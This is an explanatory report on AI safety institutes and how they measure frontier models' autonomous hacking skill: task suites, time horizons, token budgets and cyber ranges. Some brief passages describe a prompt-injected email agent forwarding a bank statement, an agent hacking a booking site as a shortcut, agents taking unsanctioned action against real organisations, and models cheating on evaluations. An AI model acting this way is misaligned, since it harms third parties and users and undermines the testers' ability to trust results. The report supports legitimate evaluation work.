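# AI safety institutes, cybersecurity testing of AI models, and common standards

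## What are AI safety institutes, and which cyber risks do they test for?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and institutes or similar government offices now exist in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The institutes test whether such a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it deceives its operators, how easily people can get round its restrictions, and how well it can break into computers. Testing for hacking has become the most developed of these fields, partly because testers can check whether the model got into the system.

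Official names vary, and several bodies have dropped the word "safety" from theirs, but the general label has stuck.

### How an institute differs from its neighbours

Unlike regulators, most institutes have no power over the companies whose models they test. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding policy paper, says that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for decisions to release one. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass or fail. Japan's institute also issues no fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car testing, in which a US agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets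 national standards, whereas AI companies take part in testing voluntarily. The EU AI Office is an exception because it is a regulator that also does some of an institute's work. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act and can demand access to a model in order to test it.

A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes down an agreed way of doing something and leaves others to apply it. Institutes contribute test methods, software and experience of what goes wrong to that work. The distinction between the two is least clear in the United States, where the centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists helping industry to develop voluntary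 standards among its tasks.

National cyber agencies have a different job from AI safety institutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations defend their networks and is interested in AI models because attackers and defenders use them, while the UK's AI Security Institute studies the models themselves. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a joint project between the two on how defenders can use advanced AI.

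Private evaluators are companies and non-profits that test models for developers or governments. Their work overlaps heavily with that of the institutes, which rely on them. The UK institute worked with the security firm Irregular on one of its studies of AI hacking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that the company Scale AI produced with the US centre to help government agencies judge the risk from a model.

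In a 2023 paper, the UK government gave several reasons for testing AI models itself as well as having developers and private firms do so. Tests that touch on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which a state will not give to a company. Developers used their own methods, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. A public tester that sees models from several developers can run the same tests on all of them and compare the results. A public body also earns nothing when a model goes on sale. The argument about sensitive knowledge is somewhat weaker for the US centre, whose mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the intelligence agencies. The first doubt about the whole case is that, as the UK government acknowledged in the same paper, the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems. At the time, that access rested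 on a pledge by the companies. A tester in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests, and a developer can in principle choose which model to hand over, how early and for how long.

An institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because the developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights") and anyone can download, run and change the model. The US centre tested GLM-5.2 this way, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

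### From Bletchley Park to "Super Intelligence"

The British institute began as a task force, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it was called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States and Singapore among the institute's first partners. The United States set up its own institute the same month, under an executive order from President Joe Biden.

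By February 2024 the British team had begun testing models before their developers released them, which is called pre-deployment testing. In April the two countries agreed to test models jointly, and late that year they published results from joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Other governments followed. Japan set up its institute in February 2024. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, South Korea did so that November, a month before its parliament passed an AI law that called for one. The version of the law that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers has an article on the institute. Australia set up its institute later, and the British institute signed an agreement with it in May 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has linked these bodies since November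 2024, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including France and Kenya. Not all ten have a body with "institute" in its name. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), on one of the network's joint tests, refers to both institutes and "government mandated offices".

In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI from here on). The department then in charge said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* lists the department's examples as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These leave out bias and harm to democracy, both testing priorities in 2023. Still, the institute's work seems to have changed less than its new name suggests. The first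 item of the 2023 priorities already included cyber-criminality, and since the renaming UK AISI has continued to publish studies of AI persuasion, flattery by chatbots and how chatbots inform or misinform voters.

The American change, in June 2025, was more political. When the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same", while Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp ideological break. Both are partly right. The institute kept its voluntary agreements with developers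 and continued to test their models, but its stated priorities now included judging foreign models and resisting what the administration regards as overregulation abroad. In December 2025 the international group also dropped "safety" from its name, which its members presented, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, as a return to the science of measurement.

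In late September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. Within weeks, the American centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Much of CAISSI's mandate matches the 2025 text nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

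UK AISI has changed departments as well as names. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) has its secretariat in a public technology agency, the IPA, under two ministries, and twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work. The table shows the main bodies in 2026.

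| Place | Current name | Parent department | Can it compel testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office | No |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | No |
| European Union | EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency, through the IPA | No |
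| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT | No |

The US answer, currently "no", could change. As of 1 December 2026, members of Congress were still redrafting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Three ways a model can be a cyber risk

Talk of "AI cyber risk" runs together three situations that have little in common beyond the computer.

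In the most familiar cyber risk, a person uses a model to attack somebody else. For example, a scammer who writes poor English might ask a chatbot for an email that sounds like it came from a bank's fraud department, and then for a fake login page to go with it. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run separate filter programs, called classifiers, on what users ask and what the model answers. Testers therefore need to find out how much the model could help the scammer if it complied, and how hard he would have to work to get past the safeguards. UK AISI has built a method for measuring such help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

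Attackers can also use a model against its own user. This matters most for agents, which are AI models set up to plan, use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a woman asks her email agent to summarise the morning's messages. One message contains an instruction, hidden from her in white text on a white background, to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. Models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they read, so the agent may send the statement. Its safeguards may not stop this, because forwarding a document is an ordinary request. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists secure operation on the user's behalf among the aims of the US centre's programme on agent standards. Attackers can also plant text in the data from which a model learns. UK AISI, Anthropic and the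 Alan Turing Institute found in October 2025 that this may be easier than researchers had believed.

An AI agent may also attack a system without being told to, as a shortcut to a harmless goal. For example, an agent asked to get a table at a full restaurant might exploit a flaw in the booking site, cancel a stranger's reservation and report success. This risk sounded speculative when the UK government listed "loss of control" among its testing priorities in 2023. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* still stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence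 Force*. Also that year, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Reducing one of these risks does little to reduce the others. Better refusals would slow the swindler down, but they would not help the diner who lost a table, because the request in that case was innocent. Each test also covers only some of the risks. Measuring a model's hacking skill helps assess the risks from the swindler and the restaurant agent, but it is almost no help in predicting whether an email agent will follow a hidden instruction.

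### Capability is only part of risk

A hacking test measures capability, meaning what a model can do under conditions the testers set, with certain tools, a certain budget and a target they built or chose. Risk is the likelihood and scale of harm in the world. It depends on several things that no laboratory test includes, such as who can get hold of the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

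According to the same December 2025 announcement, models completed around 50 per cent of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9 per cent in 2023. That is a large rise in capability, but the UK government stated explicitly that it was not an assessment of real-world risk. Risk also depends on who can use a model and how well its targets are protected. If two models have identical scores, one that is open only to vetted security staff poses less risk than an open-weight model whose safeguards a competent programmer can remove. Similarly, the same model poses less risk to a hospital that installs security updates within a day than to one with ten-year-old machines.

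Capability also works for the defence. UK AISI's engineers have used frontier models to search their own research platform for faulty settings, the sort of mistake an intruder looks for. If defenders find and repair such holes first, a more capable model could leave them safer, at least for a time. (Whether they will be first is a question about staffing and habits more than about AI.)

So a high score does not establish a high risk. A low score also gives only weak reassurance, because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. The UK government warned at the outset that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities. Institutes measure capability partly because it is the component of risk that can be tested in a laboratory.

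Cyber risks also differ in how much of the attack the model carries out. In an autonomous attack, an agent is given a target and finds a way in, moves from machine to machine and takes what it was sent to get, all without human help. In an assisted attack, a person is in charge and uses the model for particular steps. Testers call the advantage the person gains "uplift". To measure autonomy, they leave an agent alone with a target and record how far it gets. The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and compare the results, but this requires volunteers and much more time.

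A model can score poorly on autonomy and still be very useful to a human attacker. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of managing each, independently of the rest. Its chance of completing all 20 alone is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. But on average it stalls on only two of the 20 steps, so it would be an excellent assistant to a moderately skilled person who could get it past those two.

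Uplift increases the number of people who can mount an attack, while autonomy removes the limit set by skilled attackers' working hours, since one person could run a hundred agents overnight. Most of UK AISI's published cyber results concern autonomous work, and they give a much fuller picture of what agents can do alone than of how much a model improves a human criminal's abilities.

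## How is a model's skill at single hacking tasks measured?

UK AISI's basic tool for measuring what an agent can do alone is the narrow cyber task. Each task is a self-contained hacking exercise that tests one skill and has an answer a computer can check. The format comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text called the "flag".

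### One task from set-up to score

Suppose the task is to break into a small online shop. The testers build the shop on a virtual machine with no outside connection. They leave a flaw in its login page and put a random string in a file that only the shop's administrator should be able to read. Then they give the model the shop's address and ask it to find the string.

A language model can only produce text, so the testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and passes the results back. The model might request a list of the shop's pages, try an odd entry in the login form, read the error message, and continue for hundreds of rounds. Long attempts produce more text than a model can take in at once. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) therefore added a tool for its long runs that condenses the record of earlier steps.

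The attempt ends when the model submits the right string or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the units of text, usually a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes, and UK AISI has often set the limit for these tasks at 2.5 million per attempt. Scoring is simple because the string either matches or it doesn't. Scoring is harder in other fields of testing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how the institute uses other language models to grade, from 1 to 10, the laboratory instructions a model writes. The institute then has to consider whether those graders are reliable.

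A matching string proves that the model obtained it, but not that it did so by hacking the shop, and AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill, run out of tokens or refused to help. In the tests behind UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers got round this by asking again.

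Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. For this reason UK AISI repeats each task, usually ten times in the Trends Report and five times in the July 2026 study. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that finds the string in three attempts out of ten scores 30 per cent on that task. An attacker with ten tries would do much better than 30 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. (They are probably not quite independent, since a model may well make the same mistake twice, and on a real system a failed attempt could alert someone.)

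### The suite and its four levels

UK AISI had 95 of these tasks, in four tiers of difficulty, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July it had 96. Some tasks require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Others involve attacking websites, breaking badly designed encryption, or finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it.

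The tiers correspond to the experience a person would need to solve the tasks. For the July 2026 study, AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks to compare new models' results with earlier ones. Those 70 tasks fell into the tiers as follows.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
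| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The expert tier has only eight tasks, so a model that goes from never solving one of them to always solving it gains 12.5 percentage points on its expert score. The definitions of the tiers have also changed slightly. The Trends Report defined an apprentice as someone with less than one year of experience, so "apprentice-level" scores from different publications may not be strictly comparable.

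The rise in apprentice-level success to about 50 per cent in 2025 is based on that earlier definition. UK AISI reported that the best models succeeded on just over 10 per cent of these tasks in early 2024, and nearly all of the rise came after that. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could solve at least one expert-level task.

The scores depend both on the model and on "elicitation", the testers' term for their efforts to get the best performance from it. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, mostly by rewriting its instructions and giving it better tools, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

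### From success rates to a time horizon

An average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. If testers add ten easy tasks to the suite, every model's score goes up, although no model has improved. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, developed a measure called the time horizon, which is less sensitive to the mix. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

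To calculate it, testers first need to know how long each task would take a person. UK AISI had human experts do over a third of its tasks against the clock, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. The testers then record how often the model solves each task and fit a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

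P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

where P(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a human expert time t, h₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. Because of the logarithms, the step from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as the step from 4 hours to 8.

Take an invented model with b = 0.7 and h₅₀ = 60 minutes. On a task of one hour, the two logarithms cancel and P is exactly one half. On a two-hour task the chance of success is about 33 per cent, and on a four-hour task about 20 per cent. To find the 80 per cent horizon, set P(t) to 0.8. This requires b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be 1.98 doublings shorter than an hour:

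60 / 2^1.98 ≈ 15 minutes

So the same model has a horizon of an hour or a quarter of an hour, depending on how reliable it must be. The gap between the two depends on b. With b = 1.4, the curve would be steeper and the 80 per cent horizon would be about 30 minutes.

The invented model is similar to a real one. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in the suite. The second condition matters because models struggle with some things that people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard, so Sonnet 4.5 could not necessarily do everything a hacker does in 16 minutes.

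UK AISI follows METR's approach with some refinements. Its *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July 2026, describes the method as a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". A logistic curve is the kind shown above. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure scores extreme curves as worse, which prevents a few odd results from producing an absurd one. "Token-censored" means, roughly, that a success counts only if the model achieved it within a given token budget, so the testers can run a model once with a large budget and then calculate its horizon at several smaller ones. For the May 2026 estimates, AISI also redrew its sample of tasks and attempts at random a thousand times to see how much each horizon depended on which tasks were in the suite.

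### How fast has the horizon grown?

Once testers have horizons for several models, they can plot them against the models' release dates and fit an exponential curve through the best models of each period. This curve gives the horizon's doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. AISI then found that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. It did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

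Some of the apparent acceleration over a single winter, from 8 months to 4.7, may come from how the estimates were made. The 8-month figure in the AISI Trends Report covers the period from early 2023, when the 50 per cent horizon was under ten minutes, to mid-2025, when it was over an hour. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The human times changed too, since the Trends Report used only experts' estimates. Still, UK AISI had described 8 months as an upper bound from the start, so the revision went in the direction it had expected.

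The 4.7-month doubling time seems fairly robust. When UK AISI left out any one model from before Mythos Preview, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The best outside check on hacking comes from the research firm Lyptus Research, which ran 291 tasks of its own and worked with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also used METR's method, so its study checks UK AISI's tasks and data but not the idea of a time horizon. If human time is a poor measure of difficulty for machines, all three groups' estimates are affected.

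News reports tend to drop the qualifications. In April 2026, Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, an article on a letter from British ministers to businesses, reported that "AI cyber capabilities are now doubling every four months". The doubling was in the length of the tasks that models could complete in one suite under one budget, and there is no unit for measuring a doubling of "capability" itself.

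### When nothing fails

To estimate a model's time horizon, testers need some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails, because the horizon lies between them. UK AISI had almost no tasks that either Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 usually failed. The longest task in its suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt after the testers removed the limit.

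The formula shows why this is a problem. Suppose again that b is 0.7. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 128 days would solve a 12-hour task 99.6 per cent of the time, and a model with a horizon of more than five years 99.98 per cent of the time. No suite of this size could tell them apart. If a model never fails, a longer horizon always fits the data slightly better than a shorter one, so the best fit is infinity. UK AISI still gave estimates for the two models in May, with very wide upper error bars. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the scale on UK AISI's chart runs up to four days, which is eight times as long as the longest task.

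UK AISI keeps the token limit low partly so that it can compare models from different years, and partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit leads it to underestimate what the models can do. In a March 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and found that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the cost would not stop many criminals from doing the same.

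A low token limit reduces success most on long tasks. AISI found, across its own tasks and METR's, that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task would take billions. Individual tasks vary widely around this pattern, and it may not last, since Mythos Preview completed eight-hour tasks with fewer than 2.5 million tokens.

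The same work contains UK AISI's most recent estimate of the trend as of late October 2026. The 80 per cent horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, which divides the doubling time by 1.6. A doubling time of 4.7 months would become about 2.9, though this is only an illustration because the 4.7 months covers a different period. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones do, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow. Lyptus also found longer horizons at larger budgets. The Decoder reported that the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

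These latest figures need some caution. Fourteen hours is longer than the longest task UK AISI had described in May, so the number probably comes from the fitted curve and not from tasks of that length. The 2-hour figure seems low, given that Mythos Preview got perfect scores on much longer tasks under the same limit. The most likely explanation is a trend line through several models, which would run below the best of them.

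Building longer tasks would help, but experts also have to complete them to establish how long they take. An expert who spends 12 hours on a task provides one data point, and UK AISI has only a few such timings for its six longest tasks. A few timings of a month-long task would take most of a year of expert work. AISI has instead focused on harder simulations of whole networks.

### What single tasks leave out

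Even a perfect score on narrow tasks would leave much of an attack untested. In the online shop example, the testers chose the target and made sure there was a way in. A real intruder has to decide where to look and when to give up, and often there is nothing to find. No one was watching the shop's logs, so the model didn't have to avoid detection. Its task ended when it found the string, but an intruder who gets past a company's login page still has to find the machine that holds the valuable data.

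Averages over many tasks also hide some variation between tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite. A defender would learn little from a model's overall score about whether it could exploit a particular kind of flaw.

Some direct evidence suggests that skill at single tasks does not fully carry over to longer attacks. On the narrow tasks in the July 2026 study, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But in a simulated company network, where a model has to complete 32 steps in order, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill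 for the next step or had lost track of the plan.

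## Can a model break into a whole network on its own?

UK AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine separate skills into a complete attack. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to get from a first foothold to a final goal, such as control of every machine. AISI explained in its July 2026 study of open-weight models that experts had arranged the weak points in its earlier ranges into a chain. Those earlier ranges include the simulated company network on which DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

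### What a range adds to single tasks

On a range, the online shop would be only the first of many machines. The model would have to work out which other machines it could reach from there and take them over one after another until it got to the valuable data. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a model that gets stuck at the fifth step never attempts the sixth, even if it would have found the sixth easy. Something it overlooked in the second hour may also matter in the fifteenth.

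Nobody prompts the model for the next step, either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed range runs in which the model could learn whether it had completed the whole attack but got no signal of partial progress. It had to judge whether an approach was hopeless or needed more time. Real attacks have a similar structure. They link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours to weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

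The early ranges give the model access to the network from the start, so they measure what an intruder can do after getting in. They don't test the break-in itself, which is an important part of an attack, and a model that does well on them may still be poor at it.

### Steps, milestones and tokens

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, compared with 12 hours for the longest of its narrow tasks. According to The Decoder, the steps run from a first survey of the network to full takeover, and AISI's chart of the results marks nine milestones between them.

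A model's score is the number of steps it completes, averaged over its runs. Without this partial credit, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero, and the testers would have seen no progress. But a model that completes 16 of the 32 steps has not necessarily done half of the 20 hours of work. The average is a little under 40 minutes per step, but one step may take a few minutes and another several hours.

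The score also depends heavily on the token budget. AISI allowed its leading models up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, 40 times its usual limit for narrow tasks. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million. On AISI's chart, the scores of older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while those of the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at one million, the old and new models' scores would have been much closer.

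McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, found the same problem outside hacking, in tests of mathematics, software engineering and other fields. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. The team therefore recommends that testers report a curve of results over many budgets instead of a single score. The low end of the curve indicates what someone with little money could do with the model, and the high end indicates what a well-funded group could do.

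How testers divide the tokens also matters. A budget of 100 million allows one long run or ten runs of 10 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model's earlier work stays in place, such as a half-finished program. A range is that kind of task, so ten short attempts are probably a poor substitute for one long one, although the team did not include the hacking data in this comparison.

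### The first complete attacks

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and had completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The unfinished runs therefore got only a little further than Opus 4.6 did on average, and most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete runs.

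AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power station. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, so a range with seven steps can be harder than one with 32, and step counts cannot be compared across ranges. The failure is also little evidence of whether the model can attack industrial machinery, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network.

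In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that a model can become notably better at hacking without a new release. This is awkward for testers because their results apply to the checkpoint they tested, and the developer may keep training the model.

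The number of completed attacks can rise quickly because, as in the invented 20-step attack, the chances of getting through each step multiply. If the chance p were the same for all 32 steps, completing three runs in ten would require

p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3 per cent

and completing six in ten would require about 98.4 per cent. A gain of two percentage points per step would be enough to double the number of completed attacks. The real steps are not equally hard, and with only ten runs some of the difference could be luck. Still, the arithmetic helps explain how a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it more often than not within a few months.

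AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also expected that ranges like these would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and announced that it would build hardened ones.

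### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from one of these, Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a single sign-on system, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks.

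The most important difference from the earlier ranges is that the designers did not build in an attack path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models can find one themselves. The NCSC's review had found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which took this detail from another outlet's summary.

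A model that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that certainly exists, but until a model succeeded on Zero Energy, failure there could have meant that the network was secure. Without a known route, Zero Energy also has no list of steps for which to give partial credit, so the main result is whether the model reached the goal.

The models had to recover the scrambled, stored form of the administrator's password for the research section, which gives control of the Windows machines there. They started on one machine connected to the network, with no passwords or internet access, and AISI gave them only the objective.

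GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never reached it. Its failures are easier to interpret now that two models have shown the network could be breached.

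GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 at OpenAI's public prices. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the highest that AISI has used for its narrow tasks, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks would probably have counted as failures.

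Many news reports gave a much shorter time, such as the Jakarta Post's "just over five hours" for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both numbers are correct. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 5 hours and 18 minutes was the fastest of the 12 runs, which cost about $50, and the median was about 15 hours. The median is the better guide to how long one attempt would take, but the fastest run matters more if an attacker can start 12 copies at once and stop at the first success.

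Running many copies of a model at once is realistic. Diario TI reported that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than a week if done one after another, so AISI must have done several at the same time.

According to Help Net Security, AISI said the models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. That is plausible, but the earlier ranges also gave models less reason to do research, because experts had built in a route for them to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are better evidence of a difference between the models, since all three faced the same network.

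### Was the result too high or too low?

AISI listed many ways in which Zero Energy differed from a real company under attack. The table shows whether each difference probably makes the result overestimate or underestimate what the models could do to a well-protected company. Some of these judgements are debatable.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber safeguards on the models | Too high for ordinary users | The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks |
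| No security team, human or AI | Too high | Nobody investigated alarms or shut the intruder out |
| Some Windows protections off, including Credential Guard | Too high | They worked badly with the simulation, so AISI turned them off |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Too high | A careful company would have installed newer ones |
| Router misconfiguration | Too high | The models could skip part of the intended attack |
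| Narrow goal | Slightly too high | A thief would still have to find the research and remove it |
| Simple set-up, limited budget, no human help | Too low | Better tools, more tokens or an expert could improve the results |
| No internet access | Too low | The models could not look anything up |
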